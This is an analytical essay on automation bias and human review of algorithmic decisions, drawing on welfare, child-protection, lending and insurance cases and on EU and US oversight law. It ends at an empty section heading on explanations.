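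The surviving records may exaggerate how many employees saw the errors. Taylor's emails exist because she objected, and a colleague who approved debts without thinking would have left no comparable record. *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023) describes submissions from anonymous staff, who said that frontline workers and their bosses knew the debt recovery was illegal. They wrote after the scheme had collapsed, when few people would have wanted to admit that they had believed in it. The Australian Public Service Commission criticised officials for lacking the "courage and curiosity to challenge assumptions". A lack of courage suggests that an official saw the problem and kept quiet, while a lack of curiosity is closer to deference.

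Managers have the opposite incentive, because admitting they knew the system was wrong may mean admitting to misconduct, rather than to poor judgement for trusting it. Williams found Post Office witnesses "very reluctant" to accept that they had known or should have known of Horizon's faults. Their denials are therefore weak evidence that they trusted the system.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended better ways for frontline staff to give feedback, and constructive processes for managers to review and respond to it. The managers' response matters more, because Taylor had already gone to a supervisor and a help desk and emailed the head of her department. The commission also recommended publishing the tribunal's significant first-level decisions on social security. With those decisions published, lawyers and welfare groups could have seen that tribunal members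 kept rejecting averaging, while Human Services corrected one debt at a time and used the same formula to raise thousands more.

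## What staff say about going along

The Robodebt records mostly contain statements from employees who objected. Interviews, surveys and recordings can also include employees who went along, often at workplaces where staff have not learned from a scandal what they should say.

Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed frontline public officials who used algorithmic decision tools. Most often they combined the tool with their own judgement, which Snow calls "artificing". Some ignored the tool, and few deferred to it. However, people cannot report deference they are unaware of. Anthropic's analysts, for example, rarely mentioned the agent when explaining choices it had influenced. Pride could also distort the answers, since few professionals would want to tell a researcher that they defer to a computer.

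### Caseworkers' recorded meetings

Recordings made during the work do not depend on memory. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decided which of 207 reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In a randomised trial, some teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. A score below 9 meant a risk of less than 5 per cent, and a score of 20 meant a risk of 35 per cent.

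The teams read the family's history and the new report, then discussed what to do. They had instructions to open the score only afterward. When it matched their view, they said something like "sounds about right" and went on to the next case. Eiermann and colleagues found no instance of anyone questioning a score that agreed with the team.

Middling scores frustrated the caseworkers, who had to either investigate or close each case. One said she did not know what a 12 meant, and another called such scores "useless". The screen also showed how likely children with each score were to enter care, but the teams discussed only the score.

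When a score contradicted their view, caseworkers usually looked for a fault in the score. They argued that it gave too much weight to old events or to particular risks, such as a parent's drinking, or that it left out context. One team stood by its decision not to investigate possible neglect despite a score of 19. A caseworker pointed out that nothing suggested the child was malnourished, and that he had soap to wash with and had eventually got home from school.

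Some of these objections were sound, because the score did not use the new report and so could not reflect a fresh injury. Others were guesses. The caseworkers had received three hours of training, and some admitted they had not read the materials. They expected the score to rise if a parent had a criminal record, which the tool did not use.

The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided not to investigate a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker drew attention to cuts that might have had an innocent cause. In the other, a team had set aside an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, the team alerted the colleagues handling that case and proposed a joint investigation. Only some of the 207 reports went to teams that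 could see the score, so the rate of changed decisions was higher than two in 207.

Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant association between scores and decisions, but their estimate is imprecise. A family scoring 20 could still have had roughly three times the odds of investigation of a family scoring 1. Caseworkers and a good tool should agree fairly often even without influencing each other, because both are meant to identify children at risk. The lack of a clear association may mean that the teams concentrated on the new allegation, while the scores mainly reflected the family's past.

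The caseworkers knew researchers were recording them, which could have made them more careful, but Eiermann and colleagues thought self-censorship unlikely because people chatted freely about their personal lives. The tool was also new. The Northampton County supervisors whom Baron and colleagues studied did respond to high scores, but they received the scores alongside the usual case records. They may have found a score easier to use if they read it before forming a view, though the two counties could differ in many other ways.

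### Advice that confirms a hunch

Dutch police officers also preferred advice that agreed with them. *'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) gave 124 officers up to three written scenarios: a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, the officer had to choose between two places to intercept the suspects, and a mock AI system recommended one. The researchers had interviewed other officers to learn which place fitted police experience. Those officers said, for instance, that cash-machine robbers almost always escape by motorway.

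The officers rated their trust in each recommendation on a scale from 1 to 7. Advice that fitted police experience scored about 5.3, whether or not the system explained it. Advice that went against experience scored 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one. Fit with police experience had a statistically significant effect on trust, but explanations did not. Each extra point of trust raised the odds that an officer would follow the recommendation by about 28 per cent, a result that was only just significant (p = 0.045).

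Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust only advice that confirms what they already think. Their figures support a weaker claim, because officers rated even advice that contradicted their view above the midpoint of the scale. The analysis also leaves out officers who received no recommendation, whose choices could have shown where officers would have gone without advice. Neither location was the right answer, so the experiment cannot show whether officers' scepticism would have caught errors.

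Both studies suggest that staff are less likely to catch the machine's errors when they already agree with it. An officer who expects robbers to use the motorway has little reason to question advice to watch it, even when that advice is wrong. The caseworkers likewise treated a score that matched their own judgment as a sign that their work was done. If a team and the tool had both misjudged a family from the same old records, the score would have made the team more confident in its mistake.

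### Loan officers who invented reasons

Some employees must deliver a machine's decisions that they cannot change. Although they are not reviewers, their behaviour shows what people do with outputs they do not believe. In *'Let Me Explain'*, Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025) followed loan consultants at a large German bank from 2019 to 2025. They spoke to 55 consultants and 15 customers and observed the consultants at work for about 31 days.

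Consultants used to have considerable discretion, and could approve a borderline loan at a higher interest rate. In 2017 the bank gave these decisions to a predictive AI tool. A consultant now entered the customer's details, clicked a button and received an approval or a refusal. Refusals came with a page of brief reasons, which often made no sense to the consultants. One consultant could not understand how the tool could refuse someone with an above-average income and no debts because of an "unstable financial situation".

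The consultants kept this confusion from customers. They turned the screen away and gave reasons of their own, such as a new income threshold caused by inflation. One consultant remarked that the customer had no way of knowing. In one meeting the researchers observed, a consultant blamed a refusal on poor credit history and kept insisting on this after the customer said he had no outstanding debts.

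The consultants feared that customers would see no point in visiting a branch if they learned how little the consultants decided. A University of Passau article on earlier research by Mayer and others describes long-serving loan consultants who felt similarly threatened because an AI system seemed to devalue their expertise. Customers rarely argued. Most assumed that the consultant knew best, and those who doubted the explanation could try another bank. The consultants therefore got little feedback and had no reason to change what they said.

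Mayer and colleagues compared the bank with a plant-breeding company where a machine had taken over seed sorting. The seed sorters also began by inventing explanations, usually about colour. But they dealt with the same supply managers all the time, who complained that they couldn't tell from "colour" which country should get a batch. The sorters studied the machine's images until they could link visible patterns to how the seeds would grow. One said he sometimes disagreed with the machine, but then heard from buyers that the seed was good. This gave him some evidence for trusting the machine, which the loan consultants never had.

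Recruiters at a consumer goods company had another reason to go along with the AI tool that took over candidate selection. Whether or not it was accurate, it gave them more authority with senior managers, who had long doubted their choice of candidates. The recruiters' performance reviews depended on how many candidates passed the managers' interviews. Recruiters showed the managers the tool's scores and graphs as objective evidence, though one admitted she had "no clue" why it had picked out particular personality traits.

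Some lenders still leave their employees discretion. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, found that several people usually take part in a lending decision at different stages, and that they often intervene in it rather than only monitoring the system.

### Two accounts of blame

How willing an employee is to go along may depend on who will be blamed if the machine is wrong. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies calls a procedure an *accountability sink* if it leaves nobody able to change a decision or answer for it. Sustrik's essay *Accountability sinks* quotes Davies's example of a gate attendant who tells a passenger that someone with more frequent-flyer points has taken her seat. The attendant can't reverse the decision, and company policy stops the passenger from speaking to anyone who can.

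In April 1999, a KLM flight brought 440 ground squirrels into Amsterdam's Schiphol airport without the right import papers. Government officials ordered their destruction, and airport staff put them all into an industrial shredder. KLM later said its employees had acted "formally correctly" but had made an "assessment mistake". Davies points out that the only safeguard was a vague expectation that somebody would disobey. He thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to follow orders 99 times out of 100 and then act independently on the hundredth. An organisation that asks employees to review a highly accurate machine expects something similar, although it permits them to disagree.

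According to Davies, staff go along because no one ends up taking the blame. Staff can blame the procedure, and its designers can blame the staff who applied it. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI–human teams* (2026) opens with an imaginary case of this kind, in which an audit finds that a bank has been rejecting qualified applicants from a protected group. The loan officer says she followed the workflow, the software vendor says its model only made recommendations, and the compliance unit can't identify a decisive action by anyone.

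The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the reverse in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator takes the blame for the failure of a system she barely controlled, which protects the system's reputation. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. The pilots took much of the blame, though routine reliance on automation had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

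On Elish's account, the blame falls on staff, which could affect their behaviour in different ways. An employee who expects blame for every error has good reason to check the machine if she can change its output. If she expects blame mainly when she disagrees with it and turns out to be wrong, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, going along is safer. An employee who cannot change the output can only try to protect herself.

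Some evidence fits Davies's account. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports a study for the consultancy BCG of more than 1,200 managers. The managers found 18 per cent fewer errors when the researchers presented an AI as an "employee". They also assigned 9 percentage points less accountability to individuals and 8 points more to the AI. Kropp told Fortune (2026) that people who worked with AI presented in this way were essentially becoming lazier. Attention and personal responsibility fell together, but the figures do not prove that one caused the other.

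People may also avoid information that would make them responsible. Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, describes an experiment in which participants played lending officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000 loans. Participants often chose not to find out why an AI had rated one borrower as riskier than another. An officer who doesn't know the reason can later say she didn't know it was a bad one. Some participants may just have wanted to save effort.

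The Douglas County transcripts contain hints of the fear of blame that Elish's account would predict. One team worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision not to investigate "because of the score". The caseworker who saw a score of 20 said she did not feel comfortable leaving the matter there. Both decisions that changed led to more intervention, as one would expect if staff feared blame for missing a child in danger. But these are only a few remarks, and concern for the child would explain most of them equally well.

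The loan consultants do not fit either account neatly. To escape blame, they could have truthfully told customers that the computer had decided. Instead, they hid this and presented the decisions as their own. Their customers did face an accountability sink, because nobody in the room could change the decision or give the real reason for it. But the consultants went along with it to avoid looking useless. This also made them the obvious target for customers' doubts, so they partly created their own crumple zone. Davies's account therefore describes the bank better than it describes its staff's motives. The same is true of Robodebt, where some frontline staff worked inside an accountability sink and protested until their superiors silenced them.

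### In defence of procedures and machines

Sustrik does not want organisations to abandon formal procedures. A procedure can save work, prevent accidents (as a pilot's checklist does), and preserve lessons from past cases that the person following it has never heard of.

He also argues that limiting blame can bring mistakes to light. In 1991 an air traffic controller in Los Angeles, Robin Lee Wascher, cleared a jet to land on a runway where a smaller aircraft was waiting, and thirty-five people died. Wascher told her supervisor what she thought had happened, and nobody punished her. Investigators found broken radar, poor visibility and distracting extra duties. Another controller would have faced the same problems if the airport had just replaced her. Engineers at Google likewise write reports on system failures without blaming individuals, because people who fear punishment hide problems.

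Wascher's treatment differs from an accountability sink because she explained what she had done, and other people could change the conditions in the control tower. The bank's customers got neither a true explanation nor access to anyone who could change the decision. An organisation can therefore protect its staff from punishment and still let people challenge its decisions.

If the purpose of accountability is to prevent the next mistake, machines may have an advantage over people. In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, Masley argues that punishment is only a clumsy way to get better behaviour. A company, he says, can monitor a program far more closely than it can monitor an employee, and can reprogram it as soon as it goes wrong. If a self-driving car runs over a cat, for example, people know whom to complain to because the company's name is on the car, whereas a human driver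 may speed away before anyone reads the number plate.

A reader of Masley's essay objected that accountability can also mean explaining a decision, and that an AI's explanation may be a plausible story unrelated to how it reached the result. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to challenge a refusal. But the German loan consultants gave their customers explanations with the same fault, so having an employee explain the machine's decision does not solve the problem.

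Masley's argument works best when failures are visible and the machine's owner wants to correct them. People notice a dead cat on a city street, but a wrongly rejected borrower is left puzzled, and the bank's records show only another refusal. A consultant who makes the refusal sound reasonable may also prevent the complaint that would have led someone to check the tool. Even a known fault may go uncorrected if fixing it would be expensive, as happened with Robodebt's averaging rule.

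## Review in seconds and what the law demands

Computers can record how long staff spend on a case, which the staff themselves may not know. In the best-known example, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A lawsuit alleges that Cigna used an algorithm to reject hundreds of thousands of claims without the individual examination that California law requires, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

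### Refusals signed in batches

Cigna's process is called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on Cigna's list of accepted reasons for a test or treatment. If it is not, a doctor signs the refusal. According to ProPublica, doctors signed refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. People read about four words a second, so a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on every claim could have read about five words of each. A doctor who spent two minutes on one claim in every 100 and no time on the rest would have the same average. Either way, the doctors cannot have read most of the files.

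Cigna has said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine claims and never stops anyone from getting care, because it is applied after treatment. The patient may still have to pay the bill. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", but a fixed list that turns codes into refusals is rule-following automation. Cigna could better defend PxDx by arguing that medical staff used their judgement when they wrote the list. In that case, though, the signature on each refusal adds nothing, and nobody notices when a clinic has typed the wrong code or a patient had an unusual reason for the test.

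Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits but allowed them to try again, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). He also accepted Cigna's argument that three of the six named plaintiffs had no standing to sue over PxDx. He let some of the others pursue claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in plan members' interests. Those claims survived because Cigna's own requirements called for a doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025).

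No court has yet ruled on whether the doctors' review was adequate. One of the remaining plaintiffs withdrew in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two. Later that month the parties proposed a new deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to ask the judge to let them represent other patients (*Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026)). An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and faces a parallel case over PxDx in Connecticut, so better evidence than a leaked average may emerge.

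### UnitedHealth's predicted stays

A second lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care, for example in a nursing home, after leaving hospital. Patients' families sued the insurer UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023, claiming that it used the program to cut off care that doctors considered necessary.

The class action complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that more than 90 per cent of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed, and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. No court has tested the 90 per cent figure, which people often attribute to Cigna by mistake. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies nearly everything in the complaint.

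Even if both figures are right, they do not show that the program is wrong 90 per cent of the time. Out of 100,000 refusals, patients would appeal 200 and win 180, and nobody would check the other 99,800. The share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 0.18 per cent to 99.98 per cent. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the 90 per cent too high for refusals in general. But some patients with equally strong cases may be too ill to appeal, or may die first. An insurer may also reverse a refusal because a doctor has sent new records, in which case the original decision may have been reasonable given the earlier records.

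Evidence about how managers treated staff may be more revealing. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*, the health news site STAT reported on internal documents that set clinical employees a target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the days the program had projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, that allows less than five hours either way. If the target applied to an average over many patients, an employee could extend one stay but would have to shorten others to compensate. UnitedHealth says it uses the program only as "a guide". But a reviewer who has to stay that close to the projection has little power to correct it, even if she spends an hour on each case.

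The court has dismissed most of the original claims. As in the Cigna case, the surviving claims depend on what the insurer promised. UnitedHealth stated in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that members overpaid for their insurance because the company replaced the promised review with nH Predict (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave to Amend*, 2026). If a court accepts this theory, members could recover money without proving that any particular refusal was wrong.

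On 1 September 2026 a magistrate judge allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits legal challenges to prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) also gives the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence. The court has not certified the case as a class action. In March it ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records, including some on whether the company designed the program to override doctors' clinical judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. Those records could help show whether staff followed nH Predict because it was usually right or because managers measured them against it.

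### What an approval rate can prove

Researchers or companies have published how often people accept the output of several other systems. In 2014, Polish job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers into a program, which calculated a profile that the clerk could change. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that clerks changed 0.58 per cent of profiles. Clerks may have resisted more often than that, because one who disliked a result could also have recorded the answers differently. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal objected that a ministerial regulation, rather than a statute, defined the data it used.

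Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. Officers fill in a questionnaire, the program calculates a risk level, and officers can raise it. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, found in 2022 that officers kept the calculated level in 95 per cent of cases. The New York Times reported in 2024 on a judicial review of 98 killings of women, in which VioGén had rated 55 of the victims as negligible or low risk.

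Those 55 deaths are a terrible failure, but the ratings could still have been informative. If nine in ten of the women assessed had one of the two lowest ratings, women with higher ratings would have been about seven times as likely to be killed as the rest. Police could have protected some of the 55 if an officer had noticed a danger that the questionnaire missed. The 95 per cent figure does not show how often officers had such information and ignored it.

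AI agents now ask their users for approval too, for instance before deleting a file or running a command. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93 per cent of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that rate may be about right, but the figure comes from the agent's maker and does not show what share of harmful requests users refused. Anthropic also found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed.

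Reviewers should approve most of a good machine's outputs, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is checking them carefully. If a machine got 500 of 10,000 cases wrong, a reviewer who read the files carefully and corrected every error would approve 95% of the outputs, and so would one who changed one output in 20 at random.

| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
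| Outputs approved | 95.05% | 95% |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 400 | 25 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 95 | 475 |
| Errors left after review | 195 | 950 |

The approval rates are almost identical, but the careful reviewer removes more than half of the errors and the random one nearly doubles them.

The approval rate is more useful when the machine's error rate is also known. A reviewer cannot catch more errors than the number of outputs she changes, so the share of errors she catches is at most the share of outputs she changes divided by the share that are wrong. If 5 per cent of Polish profiles were wrong, clerks who changed 0.58 per cent of all profiles caught at most 12 per cent of the errors. If only 0.5 per cent were wrong, they could have caught them all.

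Cigna's reviewers spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case. Nobody can weigh a medical file in that time, so the average is much stronger evidence than any approval rate that they were passing on the software's decisions without checking them. A long review is less conclusive, because the reviewer may have been answering emails or looking for reasons to agree.

An organisation can measure review directly by mixing files with known answers into the queue, some with wrong outputs and some with right ones. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch, and the false-override rate is the share of right outputs that they override. Small tests give only rough estimates. If a reviewer catches 40 of 100 known errors, her true catch rate is probably between 30 and 50 per cent. The method works best for errors that everyone agrees are errors. In less clear cases, staff would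 first have to agree on, for example, whether a correctly calculated refusal defeats the purpose of a grant.

Reversals on appeal cover only the refusals that people challenged. An organisation can check the unchallenged decisions by having another employee decide a random sample of them afresh. The employee would need the original evidence and should not see the machine's output, since even experts tend to move towards a suggestion. Neither insurer has published results from such a test.

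### What the law asks of a reviewer

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

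The article does not say how much a human must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, points out that any nominal involvement would be enough under a literal reading. An organisation can therefore escape the rule by paying someone to click "approve". European regulators have tried to close this gap with guidance that calls for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision, considers all the relevant information and does more than make "a token gesture".

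Some of the guidance also treats it as a sign that a decision is in effect automated if the reviewer agrees with the machine very often. The random reviewer in the table would pass that test, but a careful reviewer of an excellent machine might fail it. Green objects that people often make an algorithm's results worse when they override it, so regular disagreement is not a sign of good review.

The EU Court of Justice took a different approach in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had little protection, because SCHUFA would not have counted as the decision-maker and the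 bank could not have explained the score.

After this ruling, a bank employee's signature does not necessarily take a case outside Article 22. It makes a difference only if she gives real weight to other facts, such as a recent pay rise, and is free to lend despite a poor score. The test is how much influence the score has, so even a very accurate score can count as the decision if lenders nearly always follow it.

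The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but amended it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, a test that previously appeared only in guidance. When judging whether involvement is meaningful, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act also lets organisations make more kinds of decision without human involvement, provided they tell the people affected and let them respond, contest the decision and ask for human intervention.

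Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers the reviewer in more detail. It applies to high-risk systems, including many used in welfare, hiring and credit. Makers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also allow overseers to remain aware of what the article calls "automation bias". Another article requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

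Awareness alone may not achieve much, since learning about these errors only partly helped Skitka's students. The requirement that reviewers have authority matters more for an employee who sees the error but fears her manager, though a formal power to override does little if she must also meet a target like the one STAT reported. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems with uses such as welfare and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

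Some American states have passed narrower laws. Arizona's HB 2175, passed in 2025, requires a medical director to review individually each claim or request for prior approval that a health insurer wants to refuse as medically unnecessary. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. That would be hard to do in 1.2 seconds, or by signing 50 refusals at once. In 2026 California legislated against dismissals decided by AI alone. Such a ban has the same weakness as Article 22 if an employer can satisfy it by having a manager sign the dismissal letter.

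All these laws regulate how the reviewer works or how much influence the machine has, but none requires an organisation to show that its reviewers catch errors. An Arizona medical director who reads every file but misses most of the wrong refusals would comply. In Europe, an agency could break the law by letting a program decide alone, even if the program is very accurate.

### Green's case against oversight rules

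Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven demanded "meaningful" human input. He argues that all three approaches assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which research suggests they usually cannot. People tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases. Explanations can make them trust wrong outputs more, and training does not eliminate automation bias.

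Second, he argues that the rules do harm by making faulty systems look safe. Officials who worry about an algorithm's errors can approve it anyway on the grounds that a human will have the last word. Allegheny County, for example, said its child-welfare tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers were willing to use their own discretion. Giving a human the last word also lets the agency blame the worker when something goes wrong. After facial recognition led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed sloppy investigation, although he had said that the software, used alone, would misidentify people about 96 per cent of the time. Elish described this as a moral crumple zone, and Green adds that oversight rules help to create it.

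Green finds a contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court let judges consult a risk score when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score that is supposed to improve sentences has to change some of them.

The evidence for the first argument has become more mixed since Green wrote. Angelova and colleagues' results for bail judges support him. The child-welfare trials in Colorado and Northampton County are more encouraging, although they did not test whether staff improved on the score. The second argument is harder to test, because nobody knows which systems governments would have rejected without the promise of human review. Robodebt is a partial counterexample, because the government approved it even though its promoters had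 removed most of the human checks.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, extend Green's argument to the phrase "human in the loop". They compare it to *greenwashing*, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. In their view, the phrase reassures people but leaves unclear what the human sees, when she can intervene and whether intervening makes any difference. They also note that people can lose rights when a human is involved, because protections against solely automated decisions may no longer apply. Their paper is mainly an argument about language and does not measure how often organisations mislead people this way.

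Green proposes *institutional oversight* rather than removing humans and letting algorithms decide alone. An agency must justify a system before using it. It first asks whether the use is acceptable at all. Green thinks some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be unjust even if they were accurate. The agency then considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Where little discretion is needed, a trustworthy algorithm could decide mostly alone. Agencies should not use an untrustworthy algorithm for decisions that need a lot of discretion. In the remaining cases humans should decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

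Under Green's proposal, an agency that plans to rely on human review would have to test that too, first with volunteers and then with the staff who would do the work. It would publish the results, and the system could not start until the public or an elected body had approved it. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring how staff used the system.

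This would shift the burden of proof from the caseworker to the agency's leaders, who choose the rule and the staffing. Colorado's tool might well have passed, since the trial compared staff with and without it. Robodebt's promoters would have had to show that averaged income produced correct debts, which they could not have done honestly. But officials left averaging out of their proposal to Cabinet, and they might have misled a public review too. Elected bodies can also knowingly approve harsh rules, and Dutch lawmakers shared the blame for the childcare benefits affair.

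Green's default, which leaves the decision to humans when the evidence is unclear, is also open to challenge, because Grove, Zald and colleagues found that mechanical prediction usually matched or beat experts. A fairer test would require agencies to publish the error rate of their existing human process too. Otherwise, an agency may reject an imperfect algorithm and keep caseworkers who make more mistakes, because nobody has counted those mistakes.

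### Why keep a named human decider

Even if people are poor at catching errors, there may be other reasons to want a named person to make the decision, such as allowing the person affected to contest it. She can ask the decider what evidence mattered and offer facts that the form had no room for, and a court can call the decider as a witness. This works only if the decider knows the reasons and can change the result. The German loan consultants, who invented their explanations, didn't know the reasons and couldn't change the result.

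Giving people a right to human review after a decision costs less than having a person review every case, and it concentrates attention on disputed decisions. But Green points out that the people who must request the review have already been harmed, and that many of them do not know about the right or cannot use it. If only 0.2 per cent of UnitedHealth's patients appealed, as the complaint alleges, review on request would miss almost everyone.

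The argument from dignity does not depend on accuracy. A person who loses her income or liberty may reasonably want somebody to consider her situation, even if a formula would have reached the same result. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist who studies data protection, has argued that treating people as individuals requires human judgement, because a rule can only treat a person as a member of a class. The legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision, and would prefer a right to a well-calibrated machine. A destitute applicant might also choose a correct payment from a machine over a respectful refusal from an official. The case for a human decision is therefore stronger for blame, care or custody than for calculating a tax refund.

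The third reason is responsibility. If an official knows that her name will appear on a refusal, she may take more care, and the public has someone to hold to account. But naming a junior reviewer who has seconds per case and a target to meet gives the organisation a scapegoat, while the people who set the target stay anonymous. An agency could instead name both the caseworker who considered the evidence and the senior official who approved the rule. In South Africa, the caseworker could have accepted an undertaker's invoice if the regulations had let her, and the senior official could have changed the regulations or asked the minister to do so.

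## Trials of remedies

Printing a caseworker's name on a refusal does not help her see that it is wrong. Organisations have tried other ways to help staff catch more of the machine's errors, including redesigning screens and planting errors for staff to find, and researchers have tested some of them. A fair test counts the correct decisions that staff wrongly override as well as the errors they catch.

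### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

A reviewer who records her own view before seeing the machine's output can compare the two. Recording a view first is a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that interrupts quick, habitual judgement and makes people think a decision through. Doctors use others, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs in an experiment with 199 online workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and picked a replacement. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations, but it named the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals. In the first design, participants answered before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third,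 they saw it only if they clicked a button. The table compares these designs with working alone and with seeing the suggestion and explanation immediately.

| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

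Forcing more than tripled the rate at which participants caught the AI's errors, but overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, participants found the right ingredient about 67 per cent of the time with forcing and 72 per cent without it. By this rough estimate, the loss would cancel most of the gain from catching errors. Copying every suggestion would have given the right answer 75 per cent of the time, so participants did worse than the AI alone, with or without forcing. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people decide first over making them wait 30 seconds.

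Buçinca and colleagues also report that people liked the most effective designs least, although average ratings for trust and preference did not differ significantly between the forcing designs and immediate suggestions. Participants did find the forcing designs more complex, and those who trusted or liked a system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental effort and reduce performance. Forcing designs can also slow the work, since a 30-second wait on each of 10,000 cases adds up to about 83 hours.

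In *Who Goes First?* (2022), a later study, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right. They took no longer, but were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. The Douglas County caseworkers also decided before opening the risk score, which then changed only two decisions. Deciding first is therefore most useful when the machine often errs or the reviewer has information it lacks. When the machine is very accurate, deciding first may mainly preserve the reviewer's mistakes.

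### Explanations that are quick to check

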